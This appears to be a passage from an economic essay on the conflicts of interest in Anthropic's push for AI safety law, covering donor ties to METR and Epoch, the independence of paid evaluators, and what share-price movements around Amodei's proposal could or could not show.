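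Critics have concentrated on Moskovitz. In a post that drew millions of views, Bass (2026) claimed that the evaluator METR depended on more than $7 billion of Anthropic stock in Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, and was "on Anthropic's payroll". The claims are partly documented. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify the post, notes that Forbes had reported a donated stake of up to 0.8 per cent. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May, that stake would be worth at most $7.7 billion. Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit.

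The rest of Bass's argument is inference. METR doesn't name Good Ventures, or the associated grantmaker Coefficient Giving, among its donors, though its list ends with thanks to "many others". Even if their money reached METR through another fund, "payroll" would be the wrong word, because the money wouldn't come from the employer. Good Ventures could also keep paying for evaluations after a bad year for Anthropic, since its last available tax filing showed $10.1 billion in assets. And a donor's interest in Anthropic's success doesn't establish that METR's researchers changed a finding to please that donor.

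The tie between Anthropic and Coefficient Giving is closer. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker and now works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funds many safety groups. It also supports the research organisation Epoch AI, which received $22.7 million from it in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Epoch's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matter in the dispute over regulating them, so its funding is worth disclosing. But others can repeat its comparisons on public benchmarks, which is a better way to check them than guessing what the donor wants.

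The history also makes the "funded front" version of the charge less plausible. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was already paying for work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, and in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI. Some people who feared AI later invested in Anthropic because they thought it would be careful. In Shogren's model the bootleggers subsidise the Baptists, but here some of the Baptists financed the company. These investors can now make a lot of money for their cause if Anthropic does well, which is a real conflict of interest, though it arose from their convictions.

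Shared funding can make almost any event look planned. Erickson's Townhall column suggests coordination behind Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had received a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, and the first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups had received money through Tallinn's fund. These links could arise without coordination, because people who worry about AI apply for scholarships from donors who share that worry, and they repost one another. Anthropic would also have taken a strange risk if it had arranged for an employee to denounce it a few weeks before it sold shares.

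Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest than METR, because Anthropic pays it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. If the contract is worth $200 million a year, as The American Conservative's figure implies, it is about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue, so the firm could survive losing it, though the managers who run the contract might still be reluctant to lose it.

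Anthropic also has some control over what the evaluators publish. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR would have employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. A statute could fix that weakness, so the objection is a better argument for a law than for leaving companies alone.

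Evaluators with friends at Anthropic could distort competition by being lenient there and strict elsewhere. The best test would compare METR's findings on Anthropic with its findings on OpenAI and Google, and with those of evaluators who have no ties to any of the three companies. Anthropic says it is also talking to Hugging Face about evaluating its models. Nvidia, which owns Hugging Face, opposes Anthropic on export controls and open models, so Hugging Face's staff would have little reason to be lenient.

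### What share prices could show

Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November, which gives outsiders a new source of evidence. The listing also means that the people who decide what the company lobbies for have more money at stake. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that each of the seven co-founders holds shares worth more than $20 billion. A law that raised the share price by 1 per cent would make each of them at least $200 million richer.

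An event study like those of the cotton-dust rule could estimate what investors expect from a law by measuring how share prices moved on days when news made the law more or less likely to pass. Anthropic's share price alone wouldn't be enough, because it could rise for several reasons. The share prices of its rivals and customers would help to distinguish those reasons.

| If investors expect the law to | Anthropic | Rival developers | Businesses that buy AI |
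|---|---|---|---|
| Raise rivals' costs | Up | Usually down | Down |
| Slow every developer, as a cartel would | Up | Up | Down |
| Make customers trust AI more | Up | Up | Up or unchanged |
| Cost developers more than they recover | Down | Down | Unclear |

On 30 November, when Amodei published his essay outlining a law, Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9 per cent from the previous Friday. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), a German market report, says that nobody can prove the essay caused the rise, though a critic may take it as a sign that investors expected the law to profit the company. The report also notes that the shares were already recovering. They had risen 24 per cent from a low of $73.85 on 25 November to close at $91.88 on 27 November, before the essay appeared.

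The size of the rise is the best reason to doubt that the proposed law explains it. According to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*, a price of $122.18 on 3 December implied a market value of about $1.63 trillion, so the company has roughly 13.3 billion shares. The rise of $14.57 a share on 30 November therefore added about $194 billion. If the essay made the law 10 percentage points more likely, the law would have to be worth $1.94 trillion to Anthropic to account for the whole rise, which is more than the company was worth on the Friday before.

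Cybersecurity shares also rose sharply that day, with Palo Alto Networks up 10.1 per cent, Cloudflare 11.8 per cent and CrowdStrike 8.3 per cent. Investors may have expected a safety law to increase spending on security, or the whole group may have risen for some other reason. Either way, a researcher who ignored the rest of the market would overstate the effect of Amodei's proposal. Index funds were also buying Anthropic's shares that day, and the essay contained news about the company's own delay.

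The shares had traded for only six days before the essay, whereas event studies normally use months of earlier prices to estimate how a share usually moves. A rise of 15.9 per cent would be extraordinary for most large companies, but Anthropic rose another 9.3 per cent during 3 December, when CNA mentioned no news about an AI law. One day's movement in such a volatile share is therefore very weak evidence.

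The comparison with rivals is difficult too. OpenAI was still preparing to sell shares to the public in September. Google's parent earns most of its money from other businesses and owns part of Anthropic, so a law that helped Claude at Gemini's expense might barely move the parent's share price. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also has a rocket business. A listed company that depended mainly on developing its own models would be a much better comparison, particularly if it were close to a law's coverage threshold.

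Better events to study may come when Congress considers a bill. An unexpected committee vote or veto would change the law's chances without revealing anything about Anthropic's next model. Amendments that add or remove an exemption for Anthropic's followers would be even more useful. If Anthropic's shares repeatedly fell when legislators added the exemption and rose when they removed it, while the followers' shares did the reverse, that would be good evidence that investors expected Anthropic to profit from its rivals' costs.
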